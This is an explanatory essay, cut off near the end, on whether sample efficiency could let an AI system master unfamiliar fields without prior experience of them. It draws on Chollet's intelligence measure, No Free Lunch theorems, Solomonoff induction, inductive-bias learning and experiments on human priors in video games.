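# Whether sample efficiency can let an AI system master unfamiliar domains without domain-specific experience

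## The claim, the objection and what counts as experience

Sample efficiency is a measure of how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People often score well on it. Someone who has played a lot of board games can sit down to an unfamiliar one, read the rulebook, lose a couple of times, and give the rest of the table a decent contest by the third evening. AlphaZero, a board-game program from the AI company DeepMind, played some 40 million games against itself to learn chess. (It also ended up far stronger than any human player, which is one reason such comparisons are slippery.)

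Some researchers argue that an AI system that learned as fast as people do, or faster, could master almost any unfamiliar field soon after encountering it, even if its existing knowledge was of little use there. Others answer that the board-game player learned from her two defeats with the help of hundreds of earlier games, a sense of when someone is bluffing, and the ability to read. On this view, fast learning depends mostly on earlier learning and fails in a field for which the learner has no relevant preparation.

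### How a language model might learn a card game

Suppose the makers of a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text, want it to play an obscure card game. The model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the makers run an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. They measure the text in tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average. If the game is obscure enough, the text contains nothing about it, and the model finishes pretraining without domain-specific experience, meaning data or practice from the field in question.

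The makers can then paste the rulebook into the prompt and let the model play with its parameters unchanged, which is called in-context learning. They can instead collect records of good games and adjust the parameters on those, which is called fine-tuning. Or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model plays thousands of games and they score the results and adjust the parameters to make winning moves more likely. The rulebook, the records and the practice games are all in-domain data, meaning what the learner receives from the new field while learning it. Transfer is whatever the model can use from elsewhere, such as from poker or a novel about a gambler.

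Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model already produces occasionally. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, describes it as using computing power to find good data, and adds that the model must start with some chance of reaching the right answer. He says this is why there is demand for human experts to write out examples first.

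That starting chance depends on the model's prior, which is whatever makes a learner favour some hypotheses before it sees in-domain data. A preference for simple explanations is a prior, and so is a baby's grasping reflex, though neither is knowledge in the ordinary sense. A from-scratch learner starts a task with random parameters and no earlier training, so its only prior is what its designers built into the network and the training procedure. A pretrained model's prior also includes everything it retained from its training text.

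### The argument for fast mastery

Laid out in steps, the optimistic argument goes like this:

1. What a system knows about old fields carries over to new ones imperfectly, and sometimes hardly at all.
2. A highly sample-efficient learner needs only a little in-domain data to become competent.
3. It can obtain that little quickly, by reading, asking, experimenting or practising.
4. So it masters a new field soon after meeting it, however badly its old knowledge transferred.

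The argument concedes that skill at writing code may not transfer to running a restaurant. It requires only that a system can learn an unfamiliar domain after entering it. The scenario forecast *AI 2027* relies on a version of this idea.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, states the claim most plainly in *Foom and Doom 1* (2025). He writes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is about "not knowing things, yet being able to autonomously figure them out". He imagines a large group of very fast, very able systems whose training included nothing about cryptocurrency. At first they may be unable to answer questions about it. After a day spent reading about the subject and its prerequisites and playing with the code, they would understand it more deeply than the world's experts.

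But that day amounts to months or years of study at their speed. The example therefore combines two advantages, needing little data and getting through data fast, and only the first is sample efficiency. Speed helps enormously when the material is already in a library, but much less when the learner has to wait for a crop to grow or a customer to come back.

Byrnes's evidence that such a learner can exist is the human brain. Humans used one brain design, little changed since our line split from that of the chimpanzees, to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the savannah. One commenter on the post disputed the farming example, citing the political scientist James C. Scott's point that hunter-gatherers were burning land and encouraging useful plants long before anyone farmed. That objection is harder to make about rockets, but they took a great many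 people a very long time to develop. The brain therefore shows that a general learner can master unfamiliar domains, but it is weaker evidence that one can do so quickly.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) disputes the premise that the data comes quickly. Reed argues that for most of the tasks people care about, the relevant data doesn't exist in any form a company could feed to a model. The written record is full of descriptions and advice but contains very little of the activity itself, and even a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency doesn't help a learner with no relevant examples. His example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks between sessions planning his turns and reading strategy threads, but about five minutes into play, his plan no longer has anything to do with the game. A player who learned perfectly from every session would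 still need some sessions, and each would take twelve hours and require other players.

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A developer may lack quantity (more of the same data), quality (better examples of the same skills) or coverage (data on knowledge and skills that the existing data leaves out). An unfamiliar field is a coverage problem. A sample-efficient system can learn a lot from a little data, but someone still has to collect that data.

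### The objection

The objection attacks a different premise, the one about needing little data at all:

1. Data alone never selects a hypothesis. Any finite set of observations fits many rules that disagree about the next case.
2. What picks out one rule is a prior, so efficient learning is the prior's work.
3. Priors come from earlier experience or from evolution.
4. So efficiency runs out where the prior does not fit the field.

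(Designers can also build a prior into a machine by hand, but then it comes from the designers' experience.)

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (François Chollet, 2019) gives a toy example in which a learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). The very short rule "true if above zero" fits both. The next point, −0.1, is "true". The short rule gets it wrong, but a longer method, which stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one, gets it right. Nothing in the first two points gave a reason to prefer the longer method, and if −0.1 had been "false", the short rule would have been right.

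The No Free Lunch theorem states that any two optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Chollet, an AI researcher, draws the general lesson that a method can beat chance only by suiting the problems it actually faces. The theorem does not prove that a general learner is impossible, though people sometimes read it that way. As Chollet notes, it gives every conceivable problem the same weight, whereas problems in our universe are not all equally likely.

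Better support comes from tasks where human ability drops off. People shown a flat map with a modest number of points can easily find a tour through all of them that is close to the shortest possible. Chollet reports that when they are asked for the longest tour instead, they do worse than one of the crudest methods available, which is always to go to the farthest remaining point. The two tasks are formally very similar, but Chollet's explanation is that finding a short route resembles the navigation our brains evolved for, and finding a long one doesn't. He also says that people are excellent at packing and navigation puzzles in two dimensions, much worse in three, and nearly helpless in four. This is good evidence that people are better suited to some kinds of problem than others. It is weaker evidence about learning, since people might improve at finding long tours quite fast if they practised.

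The objection is vulnerable where it moves from "some prior" to "a prior that fits this particular field". An expectation that events have causes, or that the world comes in parts made of smaller parts, would help in physics, plumbing and cryptocurrency alike. Chollet calls assumptions like these meta-learning priors and separates them from knowledge priors, which concern particular kinds of thing, such as solid objects or small numbers. He admits that the border is fuzzy, but the distinction matters. If fast learning depends mainly on broad assumptions, the objection is correct but does little damage to the optimist's claim, because one good set of assumptions would serve nearly everywhere. The claim fails for unfamiliar fields if fast learning depends mainly on narrow assumptions.

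### Experience before, experience ever, and how to count it

"Without domain-specific experience" could mean that the learner had no experience of a field before meeting it, or that it never gets any. Only the first is a serious claim. A game's designer can give ties to the youngest player or to the oldest, and no amount of intelligence will work out which from first principles. Much of law and most of vocabulary is arbitrary in the same way. Byrnes's systems begin with no experience of cryptocurrency and then acquire a great deal. So the claim worth testing is about how much experience a learner needs to become competent in a field after first meeting it.

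The amount of experience depends on where the counting starts. The board-game player needed a rulebook and a few evenings if only in-domain data counts, but a few decades if everything she has seen in her life counts. What evolution had fixed before she was born could also be counted, but there is no obvious unit for it.

Comparing lifetime totals can suggest that a person learns from far less data than a language model or from more, depending on what counts as data. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood. The largest language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, and he calls the gap close to a millionfold, though that is true only near the upper end of the range. At ten trillion tokens, the gap would be a factor of fifty thousand. If sight, sound and the other senses count too, he puts the person's total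 at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which reduces the gap to very roughly a thousandfold. Samuel Knoche, in the 2026 post *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, counts bits of information instead. He estimates that a twelve-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about fifteen times as much information as a leading text corpus contains.

However, people may not learn much from most of those bits. Patel points out that people who are blind or deaf miss a large part of this stream, yet have the same general intelligence as everyone else. If intelligence depended on the volume of sensory data, they should have fallen far behind. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes a similar argument. This is a strong reason not to rely on the fifteenfold figure, but it doesn't justify returning to the millionfold one, because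 a blind child still spends years handling objects and dealing with people.

Chollet's account of what evolution provides follows Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that humans are born with expectations about objects, agents and their goals, small numbers and basic geometry. He also thinks this innate knowledge must be fairly limited, because natural selection adds information to the genome slowly and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time, which excludes board games.

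### Chollet's ratio

Chollet's definition of intelligence puts priors and experience on one scale. The intelligence of a system, he proposes, is "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. In outline, each task contributes the expected value of

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

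and the measure averages these contributions over all the tasks in the scope, with more weight for the more valuable ones.

To give the terms a size, Chollet uses algorithmic complexity. The complexity H(S) of a piece of data S is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and H(S|L) is the length of the shortest such program when it may also consult L. Let S be the shortest program that plays a given game well enough, and let L be the learner as it stands before the first lesson. Then

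$$\text{priors} = \frac{H(S) - H(S|L)}{H(S)}$$

which is the share of the solution that the learner brings along. Experience adds up lesson by lesson. Each lesson counts for as much as it could reduce what is still missing from S, given what the learner knows at that moment, again as a share of H(S). Generalisation difficulty is the share of S that remains missing even if one has both the original learner and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. It is zero when repeating what worked in practice is good enough for the real thing.

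Suppose the solution takes 1,000 bits. A veteran of many board games already has 900 of them, so her priors are 0.9, while a novice has 200, so his are 0.2. If neither wastes a lesson, she needs 0.1 of experience and he needs 0.8, which makes her eight times as sample-efficient by the everyday standard. Chollet's scale divides by priors plus experience, which total 1.0 for both, so her advantage disappears. She may well score lower than he does, since the generalisation difficulty left for her cannot exceed 0.1. A second novice with the same priors has to go through every lesson twice. His experience doubles to 1.6 and his denominator rises to 1.8, and he is in fact the worst learner of the three.

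So a learner may need few examples because it learns a lot from each one or because it already had most of the solution. The optimist and the objector disagree about which of these explains fast learning, and counting examples can't settle it. Chollet's ratio separates the two. It also supports part of the objection, because any part of the solution the learner didn't start with must come from the domain, unless the learner finds it by luck.

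The scale is limited because it doesn't account for computation. The rules of chess already determine what perfect play is, and AlphaZero had the rules from the start. By this measure, its 40 million games gave it almost no new information and were a way of working out what the rules imply. Chollet mentions efficiency in computation, time and energy as possible additions but leaves them out of the formula.

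Nobody can calculate the ratio for a real person or model, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task, and Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical. He advises comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks that both can learn, by how much experience each needs to reach the same fixed level of skill. Comparing AlphaZero with the amateur player breaks most of these conditions. The definition may not fully capture intelligence, but a dispute about learning speed doesn't require it to. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a written dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though he accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of it.

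### Who reads the gap how

People who agree that current systems need far more data than humans do still draw very different conclusions. Byrnes thinks the human cortex shows that a much better learning algorithm exists and has yet to be found. He guesses that AGI could train from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, based largely on his views about what the brain computes. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that something fundamental is missing but concludes that AGI is probably a long way off, because data efficiency is one of several unsolved problems in basic science and nobody can schedule a solution. Knoche thinks both start from a mistake. He argues that most of the gap comes from comparing people who have a whole upbringing behind them with networks that start from random numbers, and that mostly familiar methods can close the rest by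 using more computation per example. Patel holds that the gap is real and huge. His best point against the unfair-comparison view is that even a pretrained model needs masses of expert examples for each additional skill, while an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers.

Byrnes and Knoche have since debated the question directly, and their views are closer than their posts suggest. Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's driving lessons with a robotaxi company's mileage, but he maintains that no existing algorithm could take in eighteen years of miscellaneous experience and then learn a practical skill like driving in thirty hours. Knoche grants that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing and expects them to closely resemble existing ones.

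## An ideal learner in theory: Solomonoff induction

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prediction method that starts with no knowledge of any particular field and still needs little data. No machine can run it exactly, but mathematicians can prove how many mistakes it would make. The method is a good test of the objection that fast learning depends on a prior suited to the field, because its prior is completely general.

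### Why every learner needs a prior

The No Free Lunch theorem for optimisation has a counterpart for learning from examples, which David Wolpert published in 1996. It covers only cases the learner hasn't seen, since any learner can memorise the rest. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives a small example. Suppose three cases remain unseen and the right answer to each is yes or no, which makes eight possible answer keys. Whatever the learner predicts, one key matches all its predictions, three differ from them in one case, three differ in two, and one differs in all three. If all eight keys are equally likely, every learner has an expected error of one half, the same as flipping a coin.

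As with the optimisation theorem, the result depends on the assumption that all possibilities are equally likely. Under that assumption, a forager could find a thousand poisonous red-capped mushrooms, and the chance that the next one is poisonous would still be one half. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this point using compression in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. A list of answers is compressible if some program shorter than the list can print it. By a formula they quote, the chance that a program can save even 21 bits on a random list (less than three characters of text) is under one in a million, however long the list. So the theorem assumes a world that almost certainly has no patterns.

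They conclude that the theorem should play no part in arguments over whether each field needs its own specialised learner. That seems right, but the theorem still shows that no learner does well in every possible world. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert expresses this as a sum over every rule that might be true. Roughly, a learner generalises well to the extent that it favours the rules that are in fact probable.

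### What a prior is worth in examples

A standard result quantifies this. The learner has a list of hypotheses, one of which is exactly right, and assigns them weights that add up to one. It sees examples from the same source as the later test cases, discards every hypothesis that gets one wrong, and adopts the remaining hypothesis with the largest weight. This fails only if a bad hypothesis fits every example by chance. A hypothesis that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 0.6% chance of getting a hundred examples right.

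Let $p$ be the weight of the true hypothesis. The truth always survives, so the learner never adopts anything lighter than $p$, and at most $1/p$ hypotheses can be that heavy. It follows that the number of examples needed is at most

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{p}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error rate and $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of ending up with something worse. Set both at 0.05. A flat prior over $2^{1000}$ hypotheses gives the truth a weight of $2^{-1000}$, and the bound comes to about 13,900 examples. If the truth has a weight of $2^{-20}$, the bound is about 340.

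Only the logarithm of the weight matters, so each halving of the weight adds about 14 examples. A company with a lot of labelled data can therefore manage with a fairly poor prior. Having no useful prior is much worse. A medical questionnaire with 30 yes/no questions can be answered in about a billion ways, and a rule could assign either diagnosis to each set of answers. A learner that weights all those rules equally can only guess at random on answer sheets it hasn't seen. If every sheet is equally common, it has to see nine tenths of the billion before its error falls to 5%.

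*PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) gives a version of the bound for cases where no hypothesis fits perfectly. Guaranteeing that a hypothesis's true error is within five percentage points of its error on the examples then takes ten times as much data, or about 3,400 examples for a hypothesis with a prior weight of $2^{-20}$. McAllester stresses that the guarantee holds whether or not the prior is accurate. However, a prior that puts its weight on the wrong hypotheses gives a weak guarantee, which can be worse than the one a flat prior gives.

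The formula gives the same answer regardless of where the weight came from. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the weight can be read as either a measure of complexity or a prior belief. A learner might favour the right hypothesis because it has spent years in a neighbouring field, which is how the objector explains fast learning. Or it might do so because it favours simple hypotheses in general and the right one is simple. Solomonoff's method relies entirely on this preference for simplicity.

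### How Solomonoff's method works

Start with a universal computer, which is one that can run any program in a suitable code, and write whatever is to be predicted as a string of zeros and ones. The hypotheses are all the programs this computer can run. A program of $L$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-L}$, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. (The code has to mark where each program ends, so that the weights add up to no more than one.)

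Whenever a new digit arrives, the method drops every program that printed something else. To predict the next digit, it adds up the weights of the surviving programs that print 0 next, does the same for those that print 1, and uses the two totals as odds. In symbols, the total weight behind a string $x$ is

$$M(x)=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|q|}$$

where $U(q)$ is what the computer prints when it runs program $q$, and $|q|$ is the length of $q$ in bits. The probability that the next digit is 1 is then $M(x1)/M(x)$, after a small correction for programs that stop printing.

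Suppose the data so far is 0101010101, a program for "repeat 01 forever" takes 20 bits, and one for "print these ten digits, then only 1s" takes 35. The first program has 32,768 times the weight of the second, so after ten digits the method already assigns a very high probability to 0 as the next digit. If the next digit is 1 instead, the first program is ruled out, and the method can still predict with the second. For sources that involve chance, such as a loaded die, the hypotheses are programs that compute probabilities.

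The limit on mistakes is easy to prove for a source without chance. Let $K$ be the length of the true sequence's shortest program (its algorithmic, or Kolmogorov, complexity), and suppose the learner always predicts the digit with more weight behind it. Each mistake removes at least half the remaining weight, because at least that much was on the wrong digit. The total starts at no more than 1 and never falls below $2^{-K}$, because the true program always keeps its weight. So the learner makes at most $K$ mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

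Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for sources that involve chance. If the squared difference between the method's probability and the true one is added up over all steps, the expected total is at most a constant times $K$, where $K$ is now the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes this as the key result justifying the method for long sequences of low complexity. The bound limits the total error but not when errors occur, so a source that behaves regularly for a million steps and then changes can still cause mistakes late on.

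### How far this answers the objection

Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs lets a learner master any field that has a short description, even though the preference contains no information about specific fields such as chess or cryptocurrency. Knoche wrote in a post that with a flat prior over a vast range of hypotheses, even simple tasks take an enormous amount of data. One reply was that Solomonoff induction needs enormous amounts of data only if the thing to be learned is enormously complex. Another was that it avoids needing so much data by using a very cleverly non-flat prior.

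Both replies are correct, but the cleverness is partly unavoidable. There are infinitely many programs, and infinitely many equal weights can't add up to one. Under any prior, only finitely many programs can have a weight above a given threshold, so the weights must eventually shrink as programs get longer. Some preference for simplicity therefore follows from considering every hypothesis, and doesn't have to come from experience of a field. This defeats the strongest version of the objection, that efficient learning always requires preparation for the specific field.

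Relevant experience still helps because it reduces what the learner has left to find, as in Chollet's measure of priors. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of a source that keeps repeating a long, complicated passage. A learner that has never seen the passage has to acquire all of it, but one that already has a copy needs only a short instruction to repeat it. If the earlier knowledge is unrelated, the complexity stays about the same. So when transfer is poor, the learner has to acquire the new field's full complexity but no more, which is roughly what the optimist's argument requires.

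Solomonoff induction can still need a lot of data. A source whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long has a weight of about $2^{-1000}$, the same as under the flat prior that led to 13,900 examples. A preference for simplicity saves data only when the true source is simpler than most of the alternatives.

### Computation and the choice of computer

Nobody can carry out the method exactly, because it requires running every program. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and there is no general way to tell which. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) notes that Kolmogorov complexity is computable in the limit, so one can get closer by running more programs for longer, but one never knows how close. Even leaving out every program longer than 1,000 bits still leaves more than $10^{300}$ to run. A real learner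 needs a way to find good hypotheses without trying them all, and experience may be much harder to replace in that search than in the mathematics.

The length of a program also depends on the computer. If a second computer can imitate the first using an interpreter of $c$ bits, any program for the first becomes at most $c$ bits longer on the second, so the maximum number of mistakes rises by at most $c$. But $c$ has no upper limit. For any string, however complicated, someone could design a computer that prints it from a one-bit program. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* proposes using only "natural" computers, which have short interpreters on an agreed reference machine, but notes that nobody has agreed on the reference machine.

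Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than $m$ bits, the learner is not guaranteed to make fewer than $m$ mistakes. A sufficiently contrived computer makes every program that long, so a learner that makes only $m$ predictions in its lifetime might get all of them wrong. The harm is probably modest for computers people would choose in practice. An interpreter of 10,000 bits allows up to 10,000 extra mistakes, which would be serious in a short task such as a single board game, but that total is spread over every field the learner ever encounters.

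The paper's worse results concern a learner that acts. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, uses a prior like Solomonoff's to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that gives high probability to a world in which any departure from a fixed routine brings zero reward forever. The agent follows the routine as long as it expects even a small reward from it, so it never discovers that the penalty isn't real. If the task is to predict binary digits and the routine gets only every third one right, AIXI can keep following it and do worse than guessing.

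This prior need not be very unusual. If the agent sticks to its routine whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the interpreter needed to run ordinary programs on the dogmatic computer is only about ten bits long. By the argument above, a pure predictor would make about ten extra mistakes as a result. Unlike a predictor, which sees the right answer whatever it guesses, an agent sees only the results of what it tries. This matters for the optimist's third step, in which the system gets its data by asking, experimenting or practising. Leike and Hutter note that adding a drive to explore can remove the trap, but the agent they discuss would then have to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

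### Whether real fields are simple

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data tends to have short descriptions, and that neural networks favour simple rules much as Solomonoff's method does. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained image-recognition networks on the pictures. These networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, which makes no sense for these tables, but they still learned the tables well. The sample bound accounts for most of the networks' accuracy when it gives more weight to rules that compress well.

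The same researchers tested GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, on number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, but untrained copies of its predecessor GPT-2, with random parameters, also produced simple repeating strings much more often than expected by chance.

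This is decent evidence that one broad prior can work in fields with nothing obvious in common. It is weaker evidence that those fields can be learned from a few examples, since the networks trained on whole data sets. People also tend to publish data sets that contain patterns, and a preference for repetition is very different from a preference for the laws of chemistry. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the standard design for language models, do only a limited amount of computation on each input and so cannot implement many simple and useful rules.

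Where a field does need a specialised method, choosing it may not take much data. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone compared 100 million candidate models on 20,000 held-back examples, the winner's score would very probably be off by less than 3.4 percentage points. Still, 20,000 examples is far more than a beginner in most fields gets.

Some fields have no short description. Suppose a language has 5,000 common words and specifying the meaning of each takes 20 bits, for a total of 100,000 bits. A learner with no exposure to the language or its relatives has to acquire nearly all of them. A yes/no answer supplies at most one bit, so the learner would need about 100,000 answers, whereas a dictionary supplies the same information in an afternoon of reading. The number of examples a field requires therefore depends heavily on how much information each example contains.

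### Learning the prior from other tasks

A learner can also acquire a useful prior from experience of other tasks. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, imagines a learner that faces many tasks from one "environment", such as recognising different handwritten characters. Ignoring small shifts and rotations helps with every character, so a learner that works on many of them at once can discover that it should ignore them. For neural networks that share a set of features across tasks, Baxter proves that the number of examples required per task grows in proportion to

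$$a+\frac{b}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $a$ is the number of examples a task would take if the right features were already known, and $b$ measures how many sets of features the learner has to choose from.

Suppose $a$ is 50 and $b$ is 10,000, and ignore the constants. A learner with a single task needs 10,050 examples. With a hundred tasks, it needs 150 for each, and with ten thousand, it needs 51. The learner looks far more efficient with ten thousand tasks than with one, though its method hasn't changed and its total data has grown. The number per task never falls below 50, so the learner always needs some in-domain data. To be confident that its features will also work on new tasks, it needs a number of training tasks that grows in proportion to $b$. In an experiment Baxter describes, a measure of similarity trained on 400 Japanese characters was then used to learn 2,600 others.

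Baxter's theorem gives the objector a precise account of how earlier experience makes later learning fast. It also gives the optimist a way that a system could build a broad prior without evolution or a designer, if its training is varied enough. But the guarantee covers only new tasks from the same environment as the old ones, such as another Japanese character. For a system trained on everything except cryptocurrency, it would hold only if cryptocurrency shares enough structure with the rest, and the theorem provides no way to check that in advance.

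## People playing a video game with familiar cues removed

Researchers can estimate by experiment how much people's earlier experience helps them with a particular new task. They can redraw a video game so that players' knowledge of ladders, keys and monsters no longer applies, keep the rest of the game the same, and measure how much longer players take.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, removed familiar cues from a platform game they had designed. The player moves a figure over platforms and up ladders, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Touching a spike or an angry pink creature, or falling off the lowest platform, restarts the game. The researchers told players to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but didn't tell them what the goal was. They recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody could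 play more than once.

Some versions hid affordances, which are the uses that a thing's appearance suggests, such as climbing for a ladder.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Odd ladders | Climbing required alternating left and right key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Meaning hidden | Plain coloured blocks replaced the objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
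| Affordances hidden | Empty space had textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Meaning reversed | Dangers looked like coins and ice cream, and the key and door looked dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Similarity hidden | Affordances hidden, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects hidden | Meaning hidden, and decoy blocks covered the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 |
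| All object cues hidden | Meaning, objects, affordances and similarity hidden together | 20 | 40 |

Rotating the screen so that things fell sideways raised the average time to about three minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys.

When the researchers hid all the object cues, players moved almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Players had at most 30 minutes, so the 20-minute average may understate the difficulty.

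Players also lost track of what to do. Nearly everyone who played the original game fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that broad assumptions matter even more than specific knowledge such as "keys open doors". The broad assumptions are that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. This would support the optimist's case, since broad assumptions are useful in many fields. But the version that hid objects also hid meaning, and the version that hid similarity also hid affordances. Hiding meaning added 2.5 minutes, and then hiding objects added another 3.4. Hiding affordances added 2.9 minutes, and then hiding similarity added another 2.9. Broad assumptions and specific knowledge therefore seem to matter about equally in this game.

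### How much of the gap the cues explain

The redrawn games might simply be harder to see. The researchers tested this by running a reinforcement-learning program on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for any program they had. A standard method did not come close to finishing even the smaller game in ten million steps, so they used a program with an added reward for curiosity. Hiding meaning, objects or affordances did not significantly change its performance. Hiding similarity nearly doubled the number of steps it needed, probably because its type of network has a built-in tendency to treat similar patterns alike. This is good evidence that the redrawn games were not harder in themselves, although visual clutter could still hinder people more than a network.

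The cues explain only part of the gap between people and the program. In a simpler game, about a robot and a princess, people needed about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when the game was redrawn without familiar cues. The curiosity program needed about four million for either version. People who had lost all the object cues finished a harder game in 20 minutes, which is roughly 65,000 key presses at the pace people played the simpler game. That is about a sixtieth of what the program needed for the simpler game.

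That could mean people have a better learning method, but the players still had other priors. They knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves the figure left, and that games have a goal. The researchers also built a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, which they themselves found extremely hard to finish, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. Nobody can remove every prior from an adult, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining gap is due to the learning method.

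The same prior can also hurt performance. Dubey and colleagues hid extra rewards in the empty space of another robot-and-princess game. Thirty people assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### A program with built-in assumptions

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) ran the reverse experiment in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. They gave a program called EMPA some of the assumptions that people bring to games and compared how fast it learned with how fast people did.

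EMPA represents each game as a theory with three parts:

- **Objects:** what each kind does when left alone, such as standing still, wandering or chasing the player.
- **Interactions:** what happens when two kinds touch. One might push, destroy or pick up the other.
- **Endings:** which kind of object has to run out for the player to win or lose.

A game with ten kinds of object allows more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ such theories. EMPA starts by giving them all equal weight, then gives more weight to those that best predict its observations. Even with equal weights, this is a strong prior, because the list excludes almost all conceivable theories. In every theory on the list, for instance, objects can't affect each other from a distance, and two objects of the same kind always behave alike. Picking one theory from the list takes only about 125 bits of information.

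To get that information quickly, EMPA looks for kinds of object that it hasn't yet observed touching and plans a route that brings them together. To win, it searches through possible sequences of moves, using its most probable theory to simulate the results. The search also rewards progress, such as getting closer to a key that EMPA needs.

The researchers tested EMPA and 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people per game. Everything appeared as plain coloured blocks, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster. People usually finished within 1,000 actions, and in most games EMPA's learning curve, which plots levels won against actions taken, stayed close to theirs. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key that unlocks the exit. EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the typical person. DDQN, a neural-network learner, took 250,000 steps to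 finish two levels and had not finished the others after a million.

Tsividis and colleagues measure efficiency as the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA was more efficient than people on about two thirds of the games, and its efficiency was between a tenth and ten times theirs on 79 of the 90. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less on 22. EMPA's built-in theories weren't enough on their own, since it failed many of the games when the researchers replaced its planned exploration with mostly random moves.

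EMPA also had help that people didn't have. It received a list of objects, positions and collisions instead of a picture, and the game paused until it moved. More importantly, its theories are written in the same description language as the games, so the theories it could consider very likely included the right one or something close to it. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well where the language fits the task less closely.

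People who debated Knoche's post disagreed about what EMPA shows. One commenter thought it irrelevant to the gap between people and deep learning because EMPA isn't a neural network. Another replied that it shows how much of human efficiency comes from priors, since fairly ordinary inference methods match people once given good priors. This commenter thought Dubey's experiment supports the same conclusion, because people stop being impressive when their priors don't apply.

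The reply is right that a good prior is enough for a system to learn simple games about as fast as people do. But EMPA's performance doesn't show that people learn this way, or that a network could acquire such a prior from experience. Tsividis and colleagues suspect that other systems could get similar assumptions through learning or simulated evolution, and leave open where people's assumptions come from.

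### Learning Atari games in two hours

DDQN is an old program, and newer from-scratch learners need far less practice. The standard test is Atari 100k, which gives a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games, or about two hours of play per game. Researchers convert each game's score to a common scale:

$$\frac{\text{program's score} - \text{random player's score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random player's score}}$$

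A result of 1 matches the human score. According to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), the human players had the same limited amount of practice on each game.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe a program that does well on this test by getting a lot out of each real action. It learns a world model, which predicts what will happen next, and uses it in three ways:

1. **Choosing moves.** The program simulates several possible actions in the world model and concentrates on the most promising ones.
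2. **Improving its habits.** It trains itself to propose the moves that the search preferred, so later searches start from better suggestions.
3. **Reusing old play.** It stores its past games and returns to them. The rewards in an old record reflect how badly it used to play, so it runs a new search from that position to estimate what it could achieve now.

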